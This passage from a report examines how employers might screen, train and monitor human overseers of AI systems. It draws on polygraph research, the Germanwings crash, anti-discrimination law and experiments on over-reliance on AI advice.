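A validity coefficient of .20 is closer to what an employer could expect from a questionnaire. Suppose test scores and the tendency to over-rely both follow a bell curve, and the employer again flags the 275 candidates out of 1,000 with the worst scores.

1. The worst-scoring 27.5% average 1.21 standard deviations above the mean on the test (a high score is bad here).
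2. With an *r* of .20, their tendency to over-rely averages 0.20 × 1.21 = 0.243 standard deviations above the mean.
3. The 30% of candidates who over-rely are those whose tendency is at least 0.524 standard deviations above the mean. Among flagged candidates the tendency has a standard deviation of about 0.985, so this threshold is (0.524 − 0.243) / 0.985 = 0.29 standard deviations above their own average.
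4. On a bell curve, about 39% of people are beyond that point, and 39% of 275 is about 107.

The employer has therefore flagged 107 of the 300 over-reliant candidates and missed the other 193. It has also flagged 168 candidates who are not over-reliant. Flagging 275 candidates at random would have caught about 83 of the 300.

The same method gives a worse result for sabotage. If the company flags the worst-scoring 500 or so of its 10,000 operators, it should expect to catch one or two of the ten saboteurs.

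| Feared behaviour and test | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Wrong flags for each correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, accurate test | 8 | 500 | 62 |
| Sabotage, *r* of .20 | 1 or 2 | about 500 | about 300 |
| Over-reliance, accurate test | 240 | 35 | 0.15 |
| Over-reliance, *r* of .20 | 107 | 168 | 1.6 |

Rejecting everyone the accurate sabotage test flags makes sense only if stopping one saboteur is worth turning away 62 harmless people. The last row has far fewer wrong flags per correct one, mostly because over-reliance is common in this example. Even flagging people at random would produce only 2.3 wrong flags for each correct one.

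### Looking for spies with a polygraph

The US government has faced this problem with the polygraph, a machine that records bodily responses such as sweating while an examiner asks questions. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (Fienberg, 2002), which presented the findings of a National Academies committee, described a hypothetical agency with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. If the agency set the test to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 people would fail. If it moved the cut-off so that only about 40 innocent people failed, it would miss eight of the spies. The committee considered both results unacceptable.

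The committee's full report, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (National Research Council, 2003), warned that officials who trust the test too much may relax other precautions once employees have passed, and that screening could discourage people with scarce skills from working for the agencies. In October 2006 the US Department of Energy began requiring a specific cause for polygraph screening tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009).

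Identifying future saboteurs with a hiring test is harder than using a polygraph to detect something a person has already done. When agencies used the polygraph on job applicants, they inferred future behaviour from past behaviour of a different kind, such as predicting leaks from drug use. The National Research Council found no plausible theory to justify this inference.

### What people knew about the Germanwings co-pilot

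On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner from Barcelona to Düsseldorf waited until the captain had left the cockpit, then set the autopilot to descend and kept the door locked. The aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The official French investigation report, the BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), describes his medical history.

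| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| January to April 2008 | He passed Lufthansa's selection tests, which covered reasoning, interpersonal skills and personality | Lufthansa's flight school |
| August 2008 to July 2009 | He had severe depression with suicidal thoughts, and interrupted his training | His psychiatrist and, by April 2009, Lufthansa's aviation doctors |
| July 2009 | He received a new medical certificate that would become invalid if the depression returned | Lufthansa's aviation doctors |
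| 2010 to 2014 | He passed regular medical examinations | The examiners, who all knew about the earlier depression |
| December 2014 | He began seeing doctors about his eyesight and sleep | Several private doctors |
| 10 March 2015 | A doctor suspected psychosis and referred him to a psychiatric hospital | That doctor |
| 12 March 2015 | The same doctor signed him off work for 19 days | That doctor, but not Germanwings |

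The selection tests came before his first known illness, so there may have been nothing to find. Later checks didn't detect a problem either. Instructors rated his flying above standard, and none of the pilots and instructors whom investigators interviewed had worried about his behaviour in the months before the crash. His certificate did not require regular examinations by a psychiatrist, so the aviation doctors relied on conversation and observation.

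Most of the experts BEA consulted thought his records were consistent with a psychotic depression that began in December 2014, although they could not make a firm diagnosis. Psychosis, a loss of contact with reality, is a state rather than a trait, so a personality test taken seven years earlier would have been a poor way to predict it.

Screening out everyone with a history of depression would have been a poor alternative. BEA cites studies in which about 10% of people reported having been depressed at some time. At that rate, a company with 10,000 operators would exclude about 1,000, nearly all of whom would never have hurt anyone.

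Six days after the crash, two associations of European psychologists, EFPA and EAAP, issued the statement *European (Aviation) Psychologists and the crash of Germanwings flight 9525* (2015). They argued that entry tests can help airlines choose people who cope well with stress, but cannot forecast the life events and illnesses each pilot will face. They wanted airlines and doctors to evaluate pilots' mental health repeatedly.

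### What Europe changed

The European Commission asked EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, to set up a task force, which reported in July 2015, eight months before the final accident report. EASA's *Task Force on Measures Following the Accident of Germanwings Flight 9525* made six recommendations:

- Airlines should keep two people in the cockpit at all times.
- All airline pilots should have a psychological evaluation during training or before entering service.
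- Pilots should take drug and alcohol tests, some of them at random.
- Authorities should supervise and train aviation doctors better.
- Countries should balance medical confidentiality against public safety, and share basic data on pilots' medical certificates.
- Airlines should set up support programmes in which pilots can turn to trusted colleagues.

The task force disagreed with the psychologists about repeated evaluation, saying the evidence did not support it. It still wanted aviation doctors to pay more attention to mental health at pilots' regular medical examinations.

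BALPA, the British pilots' union, objected to the entry evaluation. Rob Hunter, its head of flight safety, argued in *No evidence for EASA pilot screening plans* that the data did not support psychological screening and that politics was driving it. Hunter pointed out that the co-pilot had taken psychological tests, so another test would not have prevented the crash. He also thought EASA's cost estimate of €175 per pilot was far too low. A standard set of tests that the US aviation authority requires for some psychological conditions typically costs about €1,500. He did support colleague-run programmes.

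EASA replied to such objections in *Aircrew medical fitness* (2016). It kept the evaluation, which it considered "a proactive measure that will enhance safety", partly because the airlines' trade association already had guidance on it. But it clarified that the evaluation was meant to judge whether a pilot's personality suited the work, a more modest aim than detecting mental illness.

This reply did not provide the evidence the critics had asked for. In the same document, EASA declined to require airlines to randomly test crews for drugs, partly because it had too little data on the benefits and drawbacks. By that standard, it should have hesitated over psychological assessment too.

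*Commission Regulation (EU) 2018/1042* (2018) turned much of this into law. Airlines must ensure that pilots have a psychological assessment before they start flying passengers. Depending on their size and complexity, airlines may use an internal assessment instead. They must also give pilots access to a confidential, non-punitive support programme. The regulation doesn't specify a test or a cut-off.

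The rules took effect in February 2021. *Peer Support Evaluation* (Franklin, 2024) summarised EASA's first review, which concluded that it was too early to judge whether the rules work. Most airlines that responded had implemented them, but respondents represented only about 14% of aeroplane operators, and those most willing to answer may have been the most diligent. The review also recommended ensuring that the psychological tests are valid, an issue the critics had raised before the rules existed.

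### How candidates fake questionnaires

Many personality questions have an obvious best answer. An applicant for a job checking an AI system's output will probably disagree that constant checking is a waste of time, and can ask a chatbot when the best answer is less obvious.

Birkeland, Manson and colleagues (2006), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Job Applicant Faking on Personality Measures*, compared job applicants with people who had no job at stake. Applicants scored about 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness and 0.44 higher on emotional stability. Some of the gap may be real, since conscientious people may apply for more jobs, but much of it is probably faking. With a shift of 0.45 standard deviations, a cut-off that would fail the bottom 20% of people with nothing at stake will fail only about 10% of applicants.

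Some people exaggerate more than others, so the employer can't correct for exaggeration simply by raising the cut-off. A higher cut-off would mostly remove candidates who had answered frankly. Someone who plans to damage an AI system has an especially good reason to lie.

Employers can make faking harder. In some questionnaires, candidates choose between two equally flattering statements. Others include claims that hardly anyone could truthfully make, such as never having been late. These methods help somewhat, although an unusually punctual person may be wrongly judged dishonest. Ability tests are harder to fake because candidates can't pretend to have a better working memory than they do, though someone else could take an unsupervised test for them.

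### When screening stops people from seeking help

People can also hide problems after they are hired, and screening may give them a reason to. BEA concluded that the co-pilot probably feared losing his right to fly. He had borrowed about €41,000 for his training, and his insurance would have made a one-time payment of €58,799 if he had become permanently unfit to fly. He had no insurance against lost income and complained in an email that the condition on his medical certificate made it hard to get. His illness may also have contributed to his silence by impairing his judgement.

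Hunter told FlightGlobal that screening will "push the problem underground" if pilots fear losing their jobs. EASA had warned in 2015 that the same fear might keep pilots away from support programmes if they doubted the programmes were confidential.

Screening could backfire if it discourages people from reporting illness. Suppose 100 overseers at a company become too ill to check an AI system properly, and 60 of them tell the company doctor, who moves them to other work. The other 40 keep checking output. If the company starts dismissing people who report an illness, and only 30 come forward, 70 ill overseers will keep checking output.

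Some employers reduce this fear by limiting what people lose if they are honest. According to BEA, employees in the French nuclear industry who become unfit for their job are offered another at the same salary. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States allow some pilots to fly while taking certain antidepressants under close medical supervision. BEA reports that studies have found such programmes good for safety, because pilots might otherwise fly while depressed and tell nobody. An employer of AI overseers could adopt the nuclear industry's policy fairly easily.

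### Unequal exclusion

A cut-off can exclude a much larger share of one group than of another, even if the employer applies it identically to everyone. US lawyers call this adverse impact. It can happen even with tests that predict performance well.

Spatial ability, the best predictor in the Air Force meta-analysis, is an example. *Magnitude of Sex Differences in Spatial Abilities* (Voyer, Voyer and Bryden, 1995) found that men scored on average 0.56 standard deviations higher than women on mental rotation tests, in which people imagine turning an object. If equal numbers of men and women apply and the employer accepts the top half, it will take about 61 of every 100 men and 39 of every 100 women, so the women's rate is 64% of the men's. If it accepts only the top fifth, it will take about 28 of every 100 men and 12 of every 100 women, and the women's rate falls to 45% of the men's.

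The gap is smaller on some other spatial tests, so an employer might be able to choose one that fits the job equally well and excludes fewer women. For a job that probably doesn't need spatial ability, such as checking insurance claims, the test would exclude women for no benefit.

Tests of general cognitive ability raise a similar problem. Roth, Bevier and colleagues (2001) found a gap of about one standard deviation between the average scores of white and Black Americans, though the gap was smaller among applicants for the same job. An employer that wants to test working memory should therefore check how its own test affects different groups.

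Personality tests usually produce smaller score gaps between ethnic groups, but they may exclude people with disabilities. A cut-off on neuroticism would tend to exclude people with anxiety disorders, and questions about enjoying company could count against autistic applicants who might be excellent at spotting errors.

### Legal limits in the United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits job discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that this prohibition can cover tests even when the employer did not intend to discriminate. A power company had required a high-school diploma and passing test scores, which disproportionately excluded Black workers. It had not shown that either requirement was related to the job.

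Today an employer whose test has such an effect must show that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the employer can lose if it refuses to adopt an equally useful alternative that excludes fewer people. Guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978 treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a warning sign, and both results in the mental rotation example fall below that. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give cases of unintentional discrimination low priority. The order did not repeal the statute, so applicants can still sue.

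Under the same guidelines, a statistically significant correlation between test scores and job performance generally counts as evidence that a test is job-related. A test with an *r* of .20 could meet that standard in a large enough sample and still be wrong about most of the people it flags.

The Americans with Disabilities Act (1990) prohibits medical examinations before a conditional job offer. After the offer, an employer can require one only if it examines everyone entering the same kind of job. If it rejects someone because the results reveal a disability, it must show that the reason is job-related and necessary. Examinations of existing staff must also be job-related and necessary, which makes it hard to test a whole department for mental illness as a precaution.

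Some personality tests count as medical examinations. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a federal appeals court ruled that the MMPI, a questionnaire used partly to diagnose mental illness, was one, even though the company said it was only measuring personality. An ordinary Big Five questionnaire is less likely to qualify, but an employer takes a risk by asking about panic attacks or despair.

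The Employee Polygraph Protection Act (1988) bars most private employers from using lie detectors on applicants. Government agencies are exempt, so the Department of Energy could run its programme.

### Legal limits in the European Union

No single EU law covers personality tests in hiring. EU directives prohibit discrimination based on sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. They also prohibit neutral-looking rules that put one of these groups at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can show that the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

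The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows employers to process health data only under specific exceptions, such as occupational medicine. An applicant's consent is rarely enough, because someone who needs the job can't freely refuse. The GDPR also generally prohibits employers from letting software reject candidates without meaningful human involvement.

The EU's AI Act classes an AI system that scores the candidates as high-risk, and the duties for such systems apply from December 2027. The Act already bans AI that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. It will also require organisations that use high-risk AI to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it doesn't require personality tests.

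National law can be stricter. In France, for example, employers may ask applicants only for information directly and necessarily linked to the job or to their ability to do it. An airline can cite a regulation that requires psychological assessment, but an employer of AI overseers would have to make its own case for the test.

### What to do with people who score badly

An employer can respond to a bad score in four main ways, and the right cut-off depends on which one it chooses. It can accept more wrong flags when the response does less harm to the people wrongly flagged.

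In the example with an *r* of .20, rejecting the worst-scoring 275 candidates would reduce the share of hires who are over-reliant from 30% to about 27%. This small gain may be worth having if the test is cheap, lawful and fair. A poor score doesn't justify removing someone who already does the job well, because their record is better evidence than the test.

The company could interview flagged candidates further, just as doctors often follow a cheap screening test with a more careful one. Suppose it gave the 508 people flagged for sabotage a second check that was just as accurate and made its mistakes independently. The second check would flag about 6 of the 8 saboteurs and 25 of the 500 innocent people, so about one flag in five would be right. But the checks would not be independent if candidates could pass both by lying, or if interviewers knew the first result and looked for signs of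 guilt. The National Research Council found no serious research on combining the polygraph with other checks in this way.

An employer could give a flagged operator other duties in place of the most sensitive tasks, such as editing the records an AI system learns from. This is much less harmful than rejecting the operator if pay stays the same and the employer reviews the decision later. If the operator loses money or status, though, colleagues will learn to hide their own problems.

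An employer could supervise flagged operators more closely, for example by having a second person approve their riskier decisions. This does little harm to people who were flagged wrongly, so the cut-off can be set to flag more people. However, with an *r* of .20, the test missed 193 of the 300 over-reliant candidates, who would get no extra supervision. When a check is cheap enough, the employer should apply it to everyone. The recommendation to keep two people in the cockpit, for instance, covered every pilot, so it did not depend on identifying the dangerous one.

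## Training, work samples and monitoring compared with trait screening

An employer can train all its operators without first identifying the risky ones. But training helps only if operators fail partly because they lack something they could learn, and the obvious candidate is knowledge of AI.

### Does knowing about AI help?

People who know nothing about a technology often avoid it, while those who know a little tend to overestimate how well they understand it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested whether this holds for AI with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Japan and France. The paper predicted that people with no knowledge of AI would resist its advice, those with a little would rely on it too much, and knowledgeable people would strike a better balance.

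Participants used features such as tail shape to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. After most answers, they received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomized whether the advice was correct.

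They also scored each person's familiarity with AI, knowledge of it and experience using it, and combined the three into an AI background score from 0 to 1. The table gives the estimated chance that someone changed their answer after receiving AI advice.

| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
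| Combined background | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The curve has the expected shape, but the effect is small. People with a moderate background changed their answer about five more times per 100 pieces of AI advice than novices did. The 16% for combined background also seems to be an extrapolation. The published equation gives 16% for a perfect score of 1, but nobody scored above about 0.9. At that score, the equation gives about 19%, almost the same as for novices.

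These figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so the peak doesn't necessarily mean that beginners over-rely on AI. Accuracy is more informative. Among people who had done badly during practice, Horowitz and Kahn counted how often following advice changed a wrong answer to a right one, or the reverse. About half of these changes were improvements for people with the least AI background, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most.

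That result is promising for training, but the experiment didn't train anyone in AI. People who choose to read about AI or learn to program may have been more careful to begin with.

### Did training make West Point cadets more careful?

In May 2025, the same researchers and a colleague at the US Military Academy gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares the cadets with 702 of the original participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

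| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Average AI background (0 to 1) | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of all trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted) | 18% | 8% |
| Counted as rejecting right AI advice, share of all trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. The true gap may be larger, because they probably started with more right answers and so had more of them to abandon.

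The groups did not differ significantly on rejection. The 45% figure is misleading, however, because it is a share of all trials with AI advice, and the advice was correct in only about half of them. If the figure counted only refusals, people would have refused correct advice about nine times in ten. It appears to include people whose first answer already matched the advice, so they had no reason to switch. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often either group rejected good advice, or whether the cadets did so less often.

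Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) credits training for the cadets' results. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, but the study can't separate the effect of those lessons from other differences between the cadets and the public sample. West Point selects its students, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. The public sample came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

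The public's practice scores were also little better than guessing between two answers. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, so the cadets may have resisted wrong advice partly because they could tell the aircraft apart. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex, and the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 60% lower than the public's. AI background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice, which is some evidence against general knowledge of AI having protected the cadets, though their military training may still have done so.

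Horowitz's claims were more cautious than the headline. He told Defense One that the results suggest training "could be effective", and that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". West Point could find out whether training works by teaching a randomly chosen half of its new cadets about AI, then testing everyone before teaching the rest.

Such an experiment would be worth running because training could have a larger effect than screening. The cadets accepted about ten fewer pieces of wrong advice per 100 than the public did. Hiring only the half of applicants who score higher on need for cognition might prevent about three changes of mind per 100 disagreements with an AI, and some of those changes would have been improvements. If training accounted for even a third of the cadets' advantage, it would do about as well as screening without rejecting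 any applicants.

Operators may also benefit more from learning about their own system than about AI in general. In the chatbot experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who had just seen a chatbot make mistakes were much harder to talk out of correct answers. A course for claims handlers could use real files that their system got wrong. It should also include files that the system got right and people got wrong, or the handlers may just learn to reject the system's output more often.

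### One decision against a trust questionnaire

An employer that wants to predict how someone will treat an AI system could watch them use it. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions*, compared this approach with a questionnaire, using data from three earlier projects.

In all three, a simulated robot entered buildings ahead of the participant, looked for threats and recommended whether to put on protective gear. Wearing the gear added a little time, while meeting a threat without it added a lot. Participants had already filled in a 12-statement questionnaire about how readily they trust other people.

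The table shows how well the questionnaire and participants' early decisions predicted how often they later followed the robot. The correlations are calculated from the published regressions and account for differences between versions of the robot.

| Predictor | 198 online workers | 49 West Point cadets | 148 online workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust questionnaire | .07 | .05 | −.24 |
| Following the first recommendation | .23 | .35 | .30 |
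| Following more recommendations in the first mission | .32 | −.03 | not applicable |
| Following the first recommendation after a mistake | not applicable | not applicable | .44 |

A single yes-or-no decision predicted later behaviour in all three groups. The questionnaire predicted it only in the third group, where more trusting people followed the robot less. An employer that used the questionnaire to identify people who would follow the robot too readily could have picked the wrong ones.

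Oddly, the cadets' first decision predicted their later behaviour, but their first 15 decisions together did not. With only 49 cadets, either result could be due to chance. The cadets also worked with a different robot on each mission, so how they treated the first may have been a poor guide to how they treated the others.

The questionnaire was a weak choice for the comparison because it was designed for online shopping and its statements are about people rather than machines. But questionnaires on trust propensity and complacency haven't done much better at predicting who accepts wrong advice.

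Following the robot wasn't over-reliance, because the robots in these projects were right most of the time. An employer that turned away everyone who followed the robot's first recommendation would have lost many of its best performers.

### Measuring over-reliance directly

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) measured how often people accepted bad recommendations from an AI system. Participants acted as doctors to sick aliens and used a set of rules to work out which medicine each one needed. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. A person's over-reliance rate was the share of second-best and wrong recommendations that matched their final answer.

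In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. The researchers split those who had AI help into a more and a less over-reliant half. People's behaviour in the first ten minutes predicted which half they would be in for the last ten. Judging from the published test statistics, about 70% stayed in the same half, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Personality was less useful. The researchers measured the Big Five, need for cognition and self-rated performance under time pressure, and none of these significantly predicted over-reliance. The strongest hint was that, among people with a timer on the screen, those who thought they performed well under time pressure were more over-reliant. There were weaker hints that over-reliant people scored lower on neuroticism and need for cognition. The questionnaires were very short, so they could have missed a real effect. The published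 correlations don't show how large that effect might be, because ordinary correlations of that size would have been significant in a sample this big.

Early behaviour may have predicted better partly because little else changed. Someone who was tired or bored in the first ten minutes was probably still tired or bored in the next ten. Nobody retested the participants a week later, so the experiment doesn't show that over-reliance is a trait.

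Working conditions clearly affected how often people accepted bad advice from the AI. When the AI's recommendation appeared alongside the puzzle, people without a timer on the screen accepted 41% of bad recommendations, and people with one accepted 59%. When people with a timer had to answer before seeing the recommendation, they accepted 44%, although they took 55 seconds per puzzle instead of 41 seconds. An employer could have all operators answer first without screening them for traits.

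### How to build a work sample for overseers

A work sample would give candidates realistic cases and the AI's output for each, including errors the employer already knows about. Suppose an insurer uses 120 closed files, and the AI's draft decision is right in 80 and wrong in 40. Candidates decide each file, and the insurer calculates how often they accept the wrong drafts (over-reliance) and how often they reject the right ones.

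Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment to this, a follow-up to the alien puzzles, in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*. They planted probe questions with deliberately wrong advice, and report that two probes were enough to tell with 92% accuracy whether someone was in the more over-reliant half of 147 people. Adding response times or personality scores did not improve the accuracy.

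That accuracy probably overstates how well the probes would forecast later behaviour. The researchers seem to have defined the more over-reliant half using the same ten minutes that contained the probes, so the outcome was partly based on the probe results themselves. In the earlier experiment, a full ten minutes of behaviour correctly predicted which half people would be in for the next ten minutes for only about 70 in 100 people.

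Two wrong drafts are far too few for a hiring decision, and even ten give a very imprecise score. If a candidate accepts three of ten, their true over-reliance rate could plausibly be from 11% to 60%.

Suppose the insurer fails anyone who accepts more than 30% of the wrong drafts, and that in the long run a careful candidate would accept 20% of them and an over-reliant one 40%. The table shows how often the careful candidate would fail by chance and how often the over-reliant one would pass.

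| Wrong drafts in the test | Careful candidate fails | Over-reliant candidate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | 38% |
| 20 | 9% | 25% |
| 40 | 4% | 13% |
| 80 | 1% | 4% |

With ten wrong drafts, the over-reliant candidate passes more than a third of the time. Forty is a reasonable minimum if the insurer plans to reject people, and candidates who score close to the cut-off should probably do a second set. If the insurer only wants to identify who needs more training, ten may be enough, because a mistake does little harm.

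The difficulty of the errors also matters. In the probe experiment, easy puzzles separated over-reliant people from the rest better than hard ones did. This makes sense because almost anyone might accept a wrong answer that is hard to check, but accepting one that is easy to check suggests the person didn't look. An insurer could include some errors that any attentive handler would notice and others that take expertise to find. A candidate who misses the obvious errors may need a different way of working, while one who misses only the harder ones may just need more instruction.

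The test should also show the AI's output at the same point as the job does, since people tend to be more careful when they have to answer before seeing it.

Work samples have weaknesses too. Candidates know they are being watched, and a third of the drafts in this example are wrong. At work, the AI might be wrong once in 100 files, and a handler who was alert for two hours may stop checking after two months. Work samples were among the better predictors of success in air traffic control training, but no published study appears to have followed AI overseers from a work sample into the job. An insurer could start by giving the test to its existing handlers and comparing their scores with their later errors.

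### Planted errors and retests

Monitoring can detect a decline in attention that a hiring test would miss. An employer could plant errors among an overseer's ordinary cases, just as airport baggage screeners already face planted threats.

Judging individual overseers by planted errors takes a long time. At two planted errors a week, one overseer would need 40 weeks to face 80 of them. A team of ten would face 80 in four weeks, which is enough to show whether the team has become less careful. If nearly everyone misses the same error, the cause is more likely to be the screen layout or the training than anyone's character.

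The employer should also retest people when the AI system changes, because people adapt to the help they get. In a second probe experiment, with 526 people, Swaroop and colleagues waited about six minutes and then changed how the AI presented its advice for some of them. People whom the probes had classed as careful accepted 18% of wrong recommendations in the second half of the session if they continued with a random mix of formats, and 41% if they switched to a format that mostly showed the recommendation immediately. The researchers assigned the formats at random, so the difference probably came from the format rather than the people.

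A new version of a system may also make different mistakes. A claims handler who has learnt that the AI misreads handwritten forms might keep checking them after an update fixes the problem, and miss new errors with foreign currencies. Retests need new cases because people remember the old ones and tell their colleagues about them.

The second experiment gives another reason to prefer retests to personality scores. Over-reliant people scored lower on need for cognition and openness in the first experiment, but neither difference was significant in the second. Instead, over-reliant people in the second experiment were more agreeable, less neurotic and lower in actively open-minded thinking (the willingness to consider opinions that differ from one's own). Actively open-minded thinking looks more promising, but the researchers measured it only once and classed people as over-reliant from only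 two probes.

### Adapting the AI to the person

An employer that knows who over-relies on an AI system could change the system for them. The second probe experiment tested this. The version for over-reliant people hid the AI's recommendation whenever the AI was uncertain. The version for careful people always showed a recommendation, usually at once. Some participants received the version meant for their own group. Others received the version meant for the other group, a random mix, or a version that always showed the recommendation at once.

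The table shows how much more accurate people were than the AI alone, in percentage points. (A second-best medicine counted as half right.)

| Version | Over-reliant people | Careful people |
|---|---|---|
| Meant for their own group | +3 | +5 |
| Meant for the other group | −3 | +8 |
| Recommendation always shown at once | −3 | +9 |
| Random mix | −10 | +9 |

Over-reliant people did significantly better with the version designed for them. For careful people, the differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Overall, matching the version to the person did not significantly improve accuracy.

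The results also suggest that the insurer in the earlier example might not need to sort its staff. Careful people who received the version meant for over-reliant people were 8 points more accurate than the AI and took about 40 seconds per puzzle instead of 51. Giving everyone that version would apparently have worked at least as well as matching, and would have required no probes.

However, the researchers gave the AI an unrealistic advantage by treating it as uncertain whenever its recommendation was wrong and certain otherwise. Real systems often make mistakes with high confidence, and this approach would show those mistakes to over-reliant people.

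Other researchers have tried changing the AI's personality. In *Personality Pairing Improves Human-AI Collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2025) paired 1,258 people with AI agents to make advertisements for a think tank's report. They instructed each agent to behave as if it were high or low on each of the Big Five traits, choosing the level at random. Other people then rated the advertisements, and Ju and Aral ran a sample of them on the social network X.

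Pairing agreeable people with a neurotic agent seemed to improve their text, though they produced fewer advertisements. Conscientious people reported worse teamwork with a neurotic agent. Other effects depended on the task. People high in openness made better images with an agreeable agent but wrote worse text.

Ju and Aral tested 25 combinations of human and AI traits on 14 outcomes, which makes 350 comparisons. About 17 or 18 would be statistically significant by chance. They report more than 40, so some effects are probably real, but it is hard to tell which. Many of the outcomes, such as mutual support and cohesion, also overlap, so one chance result could appear several times.

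Ju and Aral assigned the agents' personalities at random and did not test whether deliberately matching them to people improves results. Each person worked with an agent for only 40 minutes. The experiment didn't measure whether people accepted wrong advice, so it offers little guidance on choosing an agent for an overseer. An agreeable agent might make an overseer more comfortable and less critical, but testing this would require a separate experiment with known errors.

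Pairing an operator with the wrong agent does much less harm than wrongly rejecting an applicant, because the operator can ask for another agent. An employer can therefore try pairing on weaker evidence than it would need to screen applicants by trait.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The AI Act puts more weight on what overseers can do than on their personalities. Organisations that use high-risk AI must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

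The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety law.

Article 26 doesn't specify a test, a pass mark or a number of training hours. An employer that had to defend its choice of overseer would probably find a work sample more useful than a personality score, because the sample shows directly whether the person notices the system's errors. The employer could also keep records of training and of results from planted errors to show whether the overseer was still competent a year later.

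Testing candidates can't show whether they will have enough authority or support on the job, because the employer has to provide both. An overseer might catch 38 of 40 wrong drafts in the work sample, then start a job where they have 90 seconds per file and only a manager can stop a payment.
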